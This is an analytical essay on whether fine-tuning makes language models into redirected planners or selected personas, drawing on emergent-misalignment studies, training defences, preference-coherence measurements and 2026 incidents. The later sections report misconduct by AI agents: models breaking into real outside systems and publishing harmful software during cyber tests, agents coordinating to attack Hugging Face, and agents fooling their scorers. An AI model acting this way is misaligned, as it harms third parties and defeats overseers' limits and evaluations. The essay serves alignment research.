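$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the pretrained model's probability for the text, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. In the earlier example, the pretrained model writes a function correctly 60 per cent of the time and with a bug 40 per cent of the time. If the correct version earns a reward of 1 and the buggy version earns 0, the best model writes the correct version about 80 per cent of the time when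 $\beta$ is 1, and more than 99.99 per cent of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest using this result to choose rewards. Developers could ask people how likely a text is to have some property, such as being accurate, and use the logarithm of that probability as the reward. With $\beta$ set to 1, training would ideally produce a model that predicts exactly what the pretrained model would predict given that the text has the property.

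Many rewards don't correspond to one clear condition, though. A model rewarded for helpfulness might come to predict a very helpful AI, or one pretending to be helpful. Both would score well, and the second could be dangerous even though the model would still only be predicting.

Real fine-tuned models also depart from the formula, which keeps two texts with equal rewards in their original proportions. Models trained with reinforcement learning often settle on one successful kind of answer and neglect others that are just as good. *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an essay on building safe AI from predictors, notes that fine-tuning also made GPT-4's stated probabilities match its accuracy less closely on a test of general knowledge. The essay calls this an odd side effect and doesn't treat it as confirmation that the model seeks goals. Unstable training could explain both departures,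 so they are evidence against perfect conditioning but hardly any evidence for a repointed planner.

### A character from pretraining

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a network to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, and that later training selects and refines one called the Assistant. The fine-tuned model then predicts what the Assistant would say. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. Training on a single kind of answer could therefore change the Assistant's behavior in every context, much as a novelist who decides that a character once cheated a friend will write that character differently in every later chapter.

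Marks and colleagues support this partly with studies of models' internal activity. Researchers can break this activity down into features, many of which stand for recognisable concepts. Features found in a pretrained model mostly still work after fine-tuning, and in one study fewer than 1 per cent of features were specific to the fine-tuned model. Another team found a direction in models' activity that marks the Assistant, and the same direction exists before fine-tuning, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may find reused features more easily than new ones, which would make this evidence look stronger than it is.

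Changing the characters in the pretraining text should also change the Assistant. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems made the assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. In OpenAI's experiment with similar documents, described earlier, the difference had almost disappeared on realistic conversations and agent tasks, so the effect may be limited.

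Persona selection and repointing overlap, because selecting a character also gives the network's planning a target. But under persona selection, the target comes with the character's knowledge, manners and weaknesses, and it should lose its influence when the model writes as someone else. A repointed planner would keep its target whichever character the model was writing as.

### Many separate heuristics

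Reward might instead strengthen many separate heuristics without selecting a character or giving a planner a single target. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a view like this, called shard theory, in 2022, mainly to explain how people acquire values. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, in the kind of situation where the reward occurred. This produces "shards" that each influence decisions when certain situations trigger them. A model trained on programming and customer service might have one shard for passing tests and another for pleasing customers, with no overall aim that covers both.

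This fits both the policy gradient and the maze-solving mouse, whose attraction to cheese depended on the layout of the maze. Shards can use planning, so the theory doesn't rule out internal search. But if the theory is right, new behaviour should spread mainly to situations that resemble those in training.

### When narrow training has broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of programming tasks in which the answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

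Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They trained separate copies, each on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They then asked the models 24 open-ended questions on other subjects and had another language model judge the answers. Before this training, 0.08 per cent of answers were misaligned. The figure rose to 4 per cent after training on insecure code and to between 20 and 26 per cent after training on harmful advice. After training on good answers from the same four fields, it was 1.3 per cent or less.

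A network fine-tuned on bad medical advice, for example, could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it could become misaligned in general. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that the narrow change is harder to learn. According to Kaczér and colleagues, the general change was more stable and required a smaller change to the weights. When Soligo and colleagues used a KL penalty to suppress the general change, a little further training without the penalty was enough for misalignment to spread. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the training examples as well while staying better aligned on other questions.

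Persona selection explains this. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such answers makes the Assistant more malicious in general. A character who is malicious about medicine but kind about everything else is unusual, so the network has to learn to confine the malice to medicine as well as learning the malice itself. Researchers at OpenAI also found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. Strengthening it makes misaligned answers more common, and suppressing it makes them less common. In pretraining text, the feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

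Changing the training prompts can largely prevent the broad effect. When the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, for example for a security class, the model's answers to ordinary questions stay almost entirely normal, even though it trains on the same code. On the persona account, this is because writing insecure code on request is no longer a sign of malice.

Redirecting a search can also explain most of these results. If training changes the planner's target from helping the user to harming the user, the model's behaviour changes wherever it plans. A narrower change would require both the new target and a rule for when to use it. When the prompt asks for insecure code, the planner can take that target from the prompt, so training doesn't need to change anything lasting.

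Some cases fit a change of character much better than a redirected search. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. A nineteenth-century character would do both, but a change of aim wouldn't explain why they appear together. Much of the misaligned behaviour, such as praising Nazis, also requires no planning. Most of these experiments trained models on demonstrations, while the repointing argument is mainly about outcome reward. However, Anthropic researchers have also reported emergent misalignment in a model that learned to cheat on its tasks during reinforcement learning, so the effect isn't limited to demonstrations.

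### How far the change spreads

A complete change of character should affect conversations on every subject. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, using 12 combinations of model and training data. For each of 822 prompts from real conversations, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average on the training prompts. The fine-tuned models gave the most harmful answers to the prompts closest to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean harmfulness always fell as distance rose.

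For comparison, Li and colleagues told four original models to act as an evil assistant. The average correlation with these instructions was −0.08, against −0.75 for fine-tuned versions of the same models on the same wider set of prompts. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The instructed models' scores vary widely around their average, from +0.69 in a Gemma model to −0.66 in an Olmo model, whose fine-tuned version scored −0.65. The instructed models are also told to be evil in every conversation, whereas a fine-tuned model has to infer from the text which character to play. It might play a malicious character more often when the text resembles its training data. The results do count against the idea of a single evil character that appears to the same degree everywhere.

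Experiments by Li and colleagues also count against the idea that training repoints the search at a single target. They took a model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time, and removed the direction in its activity most associated with misalignment. The rate fell to 1.3 per cent. When they instead removed the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3 per cent. If both kinds of training had given the same planner the same harmful target, the two directions should have been more alike. Changing only the format, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, also cut misalignment by about half on average.

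Other results suggest that superficial cues can control the change. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples. Most of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the answers. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly switch the models between misaligned and aligned.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that instruction, most of the trained models hardly ever claimed to be Hitler, even when questions used the format of the 90 answers. But telling them never to adopt any unexpected characters often brought back the Hitler character. The models seem to have responded to the instruction's wording rather than its meaning, as one would expect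 of a heuristic, yet the wording brought out a whole character. Training may therefore teach a network both characters and crude rules for choosing between them.

### Would a character survive long training?

Defenders of repointing can reply that simulating a whole character is wasteful, and that long training might therefore strip the character down to its planning, as in the story of the helpful agent. However, Hubinger and colleagues point out that details such as synonyms and formatting are easier to predict than the larger features of a text, and that a clear condition makes them easier still. Once training has settled the Assistant's style, maintaining it should take little of the network's capacity, so removing it may free up little. The defenders' reply is more convincing where the character's limits reduce reward, as the programmer's familiar bug did.

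Training could remove those limits and keep the character. Pretraining text now includes a lot about earlier AI assistants, and Marks and colleagues think later ones may be modeled on them. A network could use that text to simulate an AI that never gets tired and knows far more than any person. Marks and colleagues expect the persona account to weaken most if developers train models for work unlike anything a character in the text does, such as reading industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories directly. They also expect that a large increase in post-training would create opportunities for agency that belongs to no character. But developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, and by the end of the year Marks and colleagues had not found persona selection to be a worse guide.

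A predictor might also contain planning that isn't part of any character. A network predicting what will appear on a web forum tomorrow can't simulate the whole world, so it has to choose which parts to model. Hubinger and colleagues think any competent predictor probably needs some planning to manage its computation in this way. Training could in principle redirect that planner without removing anything. However, a planner that has only learned to allocate computation might be little help in repairing programs.

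Marks and colleagues describe a mixture of the two accounts that they call the router view. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users engaged. It might learn to switch characters when a user seems bored, searching for one the user likes. No character would want to keep the user talking, but the system as a whole would pursue that aim. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be simple and to generalise poorly to unfamiliar situations, and they expect its goal to be easy to predict from the training.

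### Mixing in other text and penalising drift

Hubinger and colleagues' two safeguards are mixing pretraining text into fine-tuning and penalizing drift from the original model. Kaczér and colleagues tested similar versions of both against emergent misalignment. They mixed in ordinary helpful conversations instead of pretraining text. In a further version, they chose the conversations that misaligned models predicted worst relative to an aligned model, and left out refusals.

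The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, each from a single training run.

| Defence during training | Insecure code | Legal advice | Medical advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 5% random conversations | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 5% selected conversations | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

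The KL penalty also prevented some harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on algebra in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. The model reached 30 to 38 per cent on these problems with ordinary fine-tuning, but stayed at 0 or 1 per cent with the penalty. The penalty did not stop it from learning to answer questions in Faroese. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, the model reached 87.7 per cent with the penalty and 90.7 per cent without it.

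The formula for the best penalised model shows where this drawback comes from. Suppose the pretrained model gives the right answer once in a million attempts, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best model gives that answer only about 2 per cent of the time. So a penalty strong enough to keep a model close to its pretrained predictions can also prevent it from learning to do something new.

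Mixing in other text has a different weakness, because the model can still give misaligned answers to prompts that resemble its training tasks. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. They then asked the same questions but told the model to answer in a Python template, which resembled the training tasks. With only 20 per cent insecure code in the mixture, 22.3 per cent of answers were misaligned.

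The cue doesn't have to involve code. In another experiment, 20 per cent of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on good data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers only 0.41 per cent of the time when prompted with the Python template.

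These results make it more plausible that a network could use a redirected planner only in text that looks like a task. Mixing in pretraining text would not prevent this. A drift penalty does apply to tasks, but only in the text included in training. Kaczér and colleagues calculated their penalty on the fine-tuning examples, so it did not directly limit the model's behavior on other text.

Developers could instead keep the condition in the text. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* proposes labelling training text for qualities such as correctness and niceness, training the model to predict the labelled text as usual, and asking for the desired labels when using the model. This avoids reinforcement learning, and the weights don't have to store one fixed condition. Hubinger and colleagues see promise in a similar method that labels text with its reward, but warn that asking for a much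 higher reward than any in training could be dangerous.

### Telling the accounts apart

*Using predictors in corrigible systems* suggests that a model with a goal of its own would sometimes have to give a token a probability that served the goal but was wrong as a prediction. Researchers can look for such errors, and for aims that stay the same when the character changes.

| Test | A selected character | Separate heuristics | A repointed planner |
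|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes as someone else | Its aims change with the character | Its aims fade as the text looks less like training | Its aims stay the same |
| The usual way to reach the aim is blocked | It does what the character would do | It repeats the usual steps or stops | It looks for another way |
| Researchers suppress the character's features | The aims disappear too | Only some situations change | Planning for the aim continues |

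Marks and colleagues report some early results of the first kind. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file instead of writing the poem, much as a pretrained model would. They see this as evidence against the view that there is always an agent behind the Assistant.

They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a conversation in which the user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the Assistant would solve a simple probability problem, and tails meant it would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. When asked to continue the user's message, the model gave heads a probability of 88 per cent and tails 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, it still favoured the outcome the Assistant would like, while the pretrained model usually gave each side about 50 per cent.

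A good predictor of fair coins wouldn't do this, so fine-tuning had changed more than the Assistant's own words. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, that the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters, or that the model may expect stories to turn out as the Assistant would like. A heuristic for avoiding harmful text could also explain this example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 similarly always changes the subject in a plain document of instructions for making anthrax.

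Researchers could rule out that heuristic by using tasks that the Assistant finds dull rather than harmful. They could also have the coin decide what a different character, who loves the dull task, does. If the model still favoured the Assistant's choice, its preference would not depend on the wishes of the character affected by the coin.

Even that would not prove that the model was planning, because favouring one token over another requires no search. A harder test would let the model write several pages before the coin flip and give it ways to influence the result, such as having a character swap the coin. A model whose planner had been redirected should sometimes set up the outcome in advance, and find another way if the story removes the first one.

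## Would the result be a coherent agent with aims in the world?

To count as a world-directed agent, an AI system needs to be competent at reaching outcomes and have aims that are consistent across situations. A builder who finishes a kitchen on time despite a burst pipe and a late delivery is competent in this sense. If the builder works just as carefully when the owner is away, their aims are also consistent. They may still have no interest in the kitchen once the job is over. Likewise, an AI system with a redirected planner could be competent without having consistent aims, or have both but no aims beyond its current task. Most of the worry about world-directed agents concerns aims that extend beyond the task, because a system with those might resist correction to protect them.

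### Tasks that only a result can specify

The main argument for expecting such agents starts from the work people want done. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, Gillen and Barnett point out that someone can order a cake by listing every step of the recipe or by asking for a cake. Nobody can list the steps to a cure for cancer, so people can only specify that task by describing the result, such as a treatment that removes all the cancer cells and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. A system that can do such work must be able to recognise which actions lead towards the result and find new ones when something goes wrong. Gillen and Barnett call its behaviour approximately consequentialist.

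In their sense, a goal is consequentialist if the final state of the world settles whether the system has achieved it. If $s$ is that state and $a$ stands for the system's actions, then

$$P(\text{success} \mid s, a) = P(\text{success} \mid s)$$

If the system's goal is for the patients to recover, we can judge whether it succeeded from their recovery alone, without knowing which experiments it ran. To judge whether it kept a rule against lying to them, we need to look at what it did, and the patients' later health doesn't matter.

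Gillen and Barnett accept that a real system would probably have both kinds of goal, just as chess combines rules about legal moves with the aim of checkmate. But they expect a system that searches hard for ways to succeed to find ways around simple rules. For example, a system forbidden to say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which facts to reveal. A rule against leaving people with false beliefs is harder to get around, but it is partly about outcomes.

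This is a convincing argument for competence but a weaker one for consistency, because the system could take its goal from its instructions and drop it when the project ends. Gillen and Barnett define consequentialism by behaviour, so a predictor playing a brilliant medical researcher would also count as consequentialist.

They also give a reason why aims might become less stable as tasks get harder. Original research requires facts and skills that the system did not learn in training, and new knowledge can change the aims a system seems to have. Suppose developers penalise a system whenever it tricks the program that checks its answers. The system might stop because it now has an aim that rules out cheating, or because it falsely believes that cheating never works. It would behave the same way in either case until it learned enough to correct the belief.

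### Competence without coherence

A commenter on Soares's essay about the sharp left turn asked why an AI system should learn to pursue goals coherently before it learns to do excellent science, or at about the same time. One possible answer is that both depend on the same underlying structure. The commenter replied by analogy that someone living before the industrial revolution, knowing that matter and energy are equivalent, might have predicted that people would soon create huge amounts of matter because they would soon control huge amounts of energy. That prediction would have been badly wrong despite the correct physics, because making even a little matter takes an enormous amount of energy. Superhuman science might similarly arrive long before coherent goals.

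As people got better at planning and at understanding the world, they became more goal-directed, but their preferences still conflict. A surgeon can concentrate on one patient for twelve hours and then smoke on the way home despite having promised to quit. This is some evidence that full coherence may be hard to reach, and that a system can do most jobs well without it.

A coherent planner could have a target that ends when the task does, as a chess program's target ends with checkmate. Outcome reward could easily produce such targets because the verifier scores each attempt separately. But it wouldn't rule out longer-term targets that lead to the same actions in training.

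Soares describes a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's in which a very capable system is given a deliberately limited goal. It must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry that exactly takes enormous ability, and stopping afterwards means leaving that ability unused. Soares thinks nobody knows how to build such a system. One difficulty is that a system whose only goal is to have the strawberries on the plate could always make that slightly more certain, for example by guarding the plate. A planner that stops once its result is good enough wouldn't have this problem, so whether it arises depends on which kind of planner training produces.

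### Do failures follow a pattern?

If a model consistently pursued the wrong aim, its failures should have something in common. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same question at least 30 times and splitting their error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and all variance if its answers scatter around the right one. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They measured it in Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family, using science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

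On all these tasks, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Long reasoning usually means a hard question, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were much less consistent. But the extra length may not have caused the inconsistency, since a model that has lost track of the problem probably also writes more.

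As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors became less consistent or stayed about the same. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail in ways that don't serve any stable goal.

The measure has a peculiarity that makes comparisons between models harder to interpret. Suppose a programming task has one test, which the model's program passes with probability $p$. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Error-incoherence is then

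$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

On a single test, a model's incoherence score rises as the model improves. A model that always fails scores 0, and one that passes nine times out of ten scores 0.9. With many tests, the effect of improvement depends on whether the model keeps failing the same ones. This can't easily explain why long and short attempts differed in incoherence, because their accuracy was similar.

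Inconsistent errors also don't show that a model lacks a consistent aim. A student who tries the same hard problem five times may get five different wrong answers while wanting the right one every time. Nor do consistent errors show an unusual aim, since a student with a false belief about chemistry will make the same mistake each time without wanting anything unusual. The measure is therefore better evidence about competence than about aims.

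One of the experiments bears more directly on repointing. Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They take this to mean that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps. However, these networks learned only by imitation. Outcome reward would have penalised drifting off course, so it might have produced steadier pursuit.

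An agent can also make up for unsteady steps by correcting its errors. In the experiments, averaging several answers from one model reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world usually can't repeat an action 32 times and average the results, but it can check its results and try again. A planner that kept comparing its progress with its target would do this, so agents that check their work well could become more coherent even if each step stayed noisy.

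The researchers also acknowledge that their tasks had clear right answers, and they think the models' training had rewarded more or less the right thing. If training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. The results are therefore weak evidence about a planner whose training has given it an unintended goal.

### Do models have consistent preferences?

Other researchers have looked for stable aims by asking models to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then tried to explain all of a model's choices with one utility function, which gives every outcome a value. In their version, outcome $x$ has an average value $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the model should prefer $x$ to $y$ with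 probability

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84 per cent of the time.

This fitted larger models better. Their choices also contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent. When these models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60 per cent of the time. Larger models also gave lower values to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't mean the models actively resist change.

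Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, dispute how much such choices reveal. They gave five leading models survey questions and changed only the presentation, for example by reversing the order of the options. On a scale from 0 to 1, this often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in 15 countries. They also report that Mazeika and colleagues' high-level findings did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues had presented each pair in both orders and combined the results. That keeps a bias toward the first option from distorting the ranking, but it can't correct for forcing a model to choose when it has no preference.

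Models may also act differently from the preferences they state, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models' preferences were surprisingly similar. They favoured explaining concepts, and avoided making ethical judgements and answering questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite kinds of question was typically large enough for it to choose the favourite 97 per cent of the time. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. Yamin and colleagues (2026), cited by Wang and colleagues, found only moderate coherence when they tested preferences through choices.

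These preferences don't look much like the target of a repointed planner. More capable models tended to have a stronger preference against long stretches of dull work such as alphabetical sorting, even though training often rewards such work. Nearly all the models most liked questions whose answers resembled what models write when they can write anything. Wang and colleagues think many of the preferences are hard to explain by what training rewarded. They also cite Zhou and Ackerman (2026), who tried to get better work out of models by appealing to their preferences and found no reliable effect. A planner that aimed at these things should have worked harder to get them.

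A character that a model plays can also have a consistent ranking. Mazeika and colleagues used a single Llama model to simulate more than 30 political figures and groups, and worked out utilities for each. The utilities divided clearly between left and right. A utility function fitted to a model's usual answers may therefore describe only the assistant it usually plays.

Even when a model judges someone else's preferences, its judgements may be inconsistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models how much a person would pay for various flights, flats and hotels. If the person would pay 100 dollars for one hotel and 80 for another, then 20 dollars should make up for getting the second instead of the first, but the models' answers had large and persistent inconsistencies of this kind. An agent that used such judgements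 to plan for a user could pursue different trade-offs depending on how it framed the question.

### Persistence in Anthropic's incidents

Preference tests cover a single choice, but several incidents in 2026 show what models do over many hours. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Individual runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

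In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a real company's database. It took more than 1,300 actions between choosing this plan and publishing the software. It met repeated obstacles and kept changing its approach, but it worked towards the same result throughout. Its actions had real effects on the world, and they are strong evidence of competence at pursuing an outcome.

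Anthropic then reran parts of the record with small changes to see how firmly the model stuck to its course of action. In one experiment, the researchers added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns since the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Mythos 5 followed the reminder at first but not three turns later, which fits neither a firm aim of staying within its limits nor a firm aim of getting the secret at any cost. Its behavior seems to have depended heavily on the most recent text. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's own continued activity overrides the instruction. A predictor would also behave this way, because a long record of an attack makes more of the attack likely, and so would a planner that took its target from the text.

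The model's reasoning about its surroundings was more worrying. It kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1 per cent of its actions. At one point in the reruns, the model said that its target might be real about 11 per cent of the time, and about 88 per cent when the evidence was stronger, but it carried on about 45 per cent of the time in both cases. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet reliably stopped it from continuing by the same route.

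We would expect reasoning like this if a planner's target were finishing the task and the planner influenced how the model interpreted evidence. But the model had already written many times that it was in a simulation, and a predictor would tend to stay consistent with those statements. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

In another case, an unreleased research model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. This is weak evidence of a stable concern for outsiders, because when Anthropic reran the record from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. It always stopped if the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. Its original target had shut down partway through the test, and in reruns where the instructions offered a way to quit without penalty, the model always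 quit within four turns of discovering the shutdown. It therefore did not pursue the secret regardless of its instructions, although a planner aimed at satisfying those instructions might have done the same.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks in any of the four cases, and no attempts to avoid oversight. The company was judging its own models, but it has arranged for METR, which evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. This kind of recklessness is therefore not an inevitable result of greater ability.

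### Agents that gave up their own tasks

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides better evidence of aims that go beyond a single task. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by its chief scientist and two METR researchers, describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95 per cent were copies of one unreleased research model.

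Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had got their answers. They could have had full marks much earlier by submitting answers they had already worked out.

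This fits a planner that aims for a high score, and the agents had many different tasks, so the aim was at least not specific to one program. But they were all taking the same kind of test, and they had been told they would fail if they used an unapproved method. An agent with no lasting interest in scores might also have concentrated on the scorer in that situation. The investigation did not cover what the same model did with other work, so we can't tell from it whether the aim was consistent.

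Some agents even took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would help the others. One agent came to aim at more than passing its own test. It still had a very large budget for further work, but after the others urged it to go ahead, it reasoned that its own chances of success were probably close to zero and that a sacrifice was therefore rational.

These sacrifices have less dramatic explanations. Many of the agents thought they had already spoiled their own attempts, so they had little to lose. One that still expected to pass called off a risky experiment and protected its own result. According to one researcher, developers had also trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so helping others may have been a learned habit. Only 21 of the 100 agents mentioned helping peers as a motive in their reasoning, and the investigators did not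 have time to check the classifications in detail.

The agents' scruples were just as uneven. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but very few held back. One refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Another, which had helped start the attack, vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. Nearly all the agents were copies of the same model, so its weights alone did not determine how an agent would act, and what each one had read and written made a large difference.

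The shared project lasted longer than many of the agents working on it. When the agent that had set up the message board was running low on budget, it sent its notes to a newer copy with the same task, and that copy then organised hundreds of others. New agents read the messages and often soon took up the work. The project's aims could persist because the agents had written them down where other copies would find them, even if no agent had acquired those aims in training.
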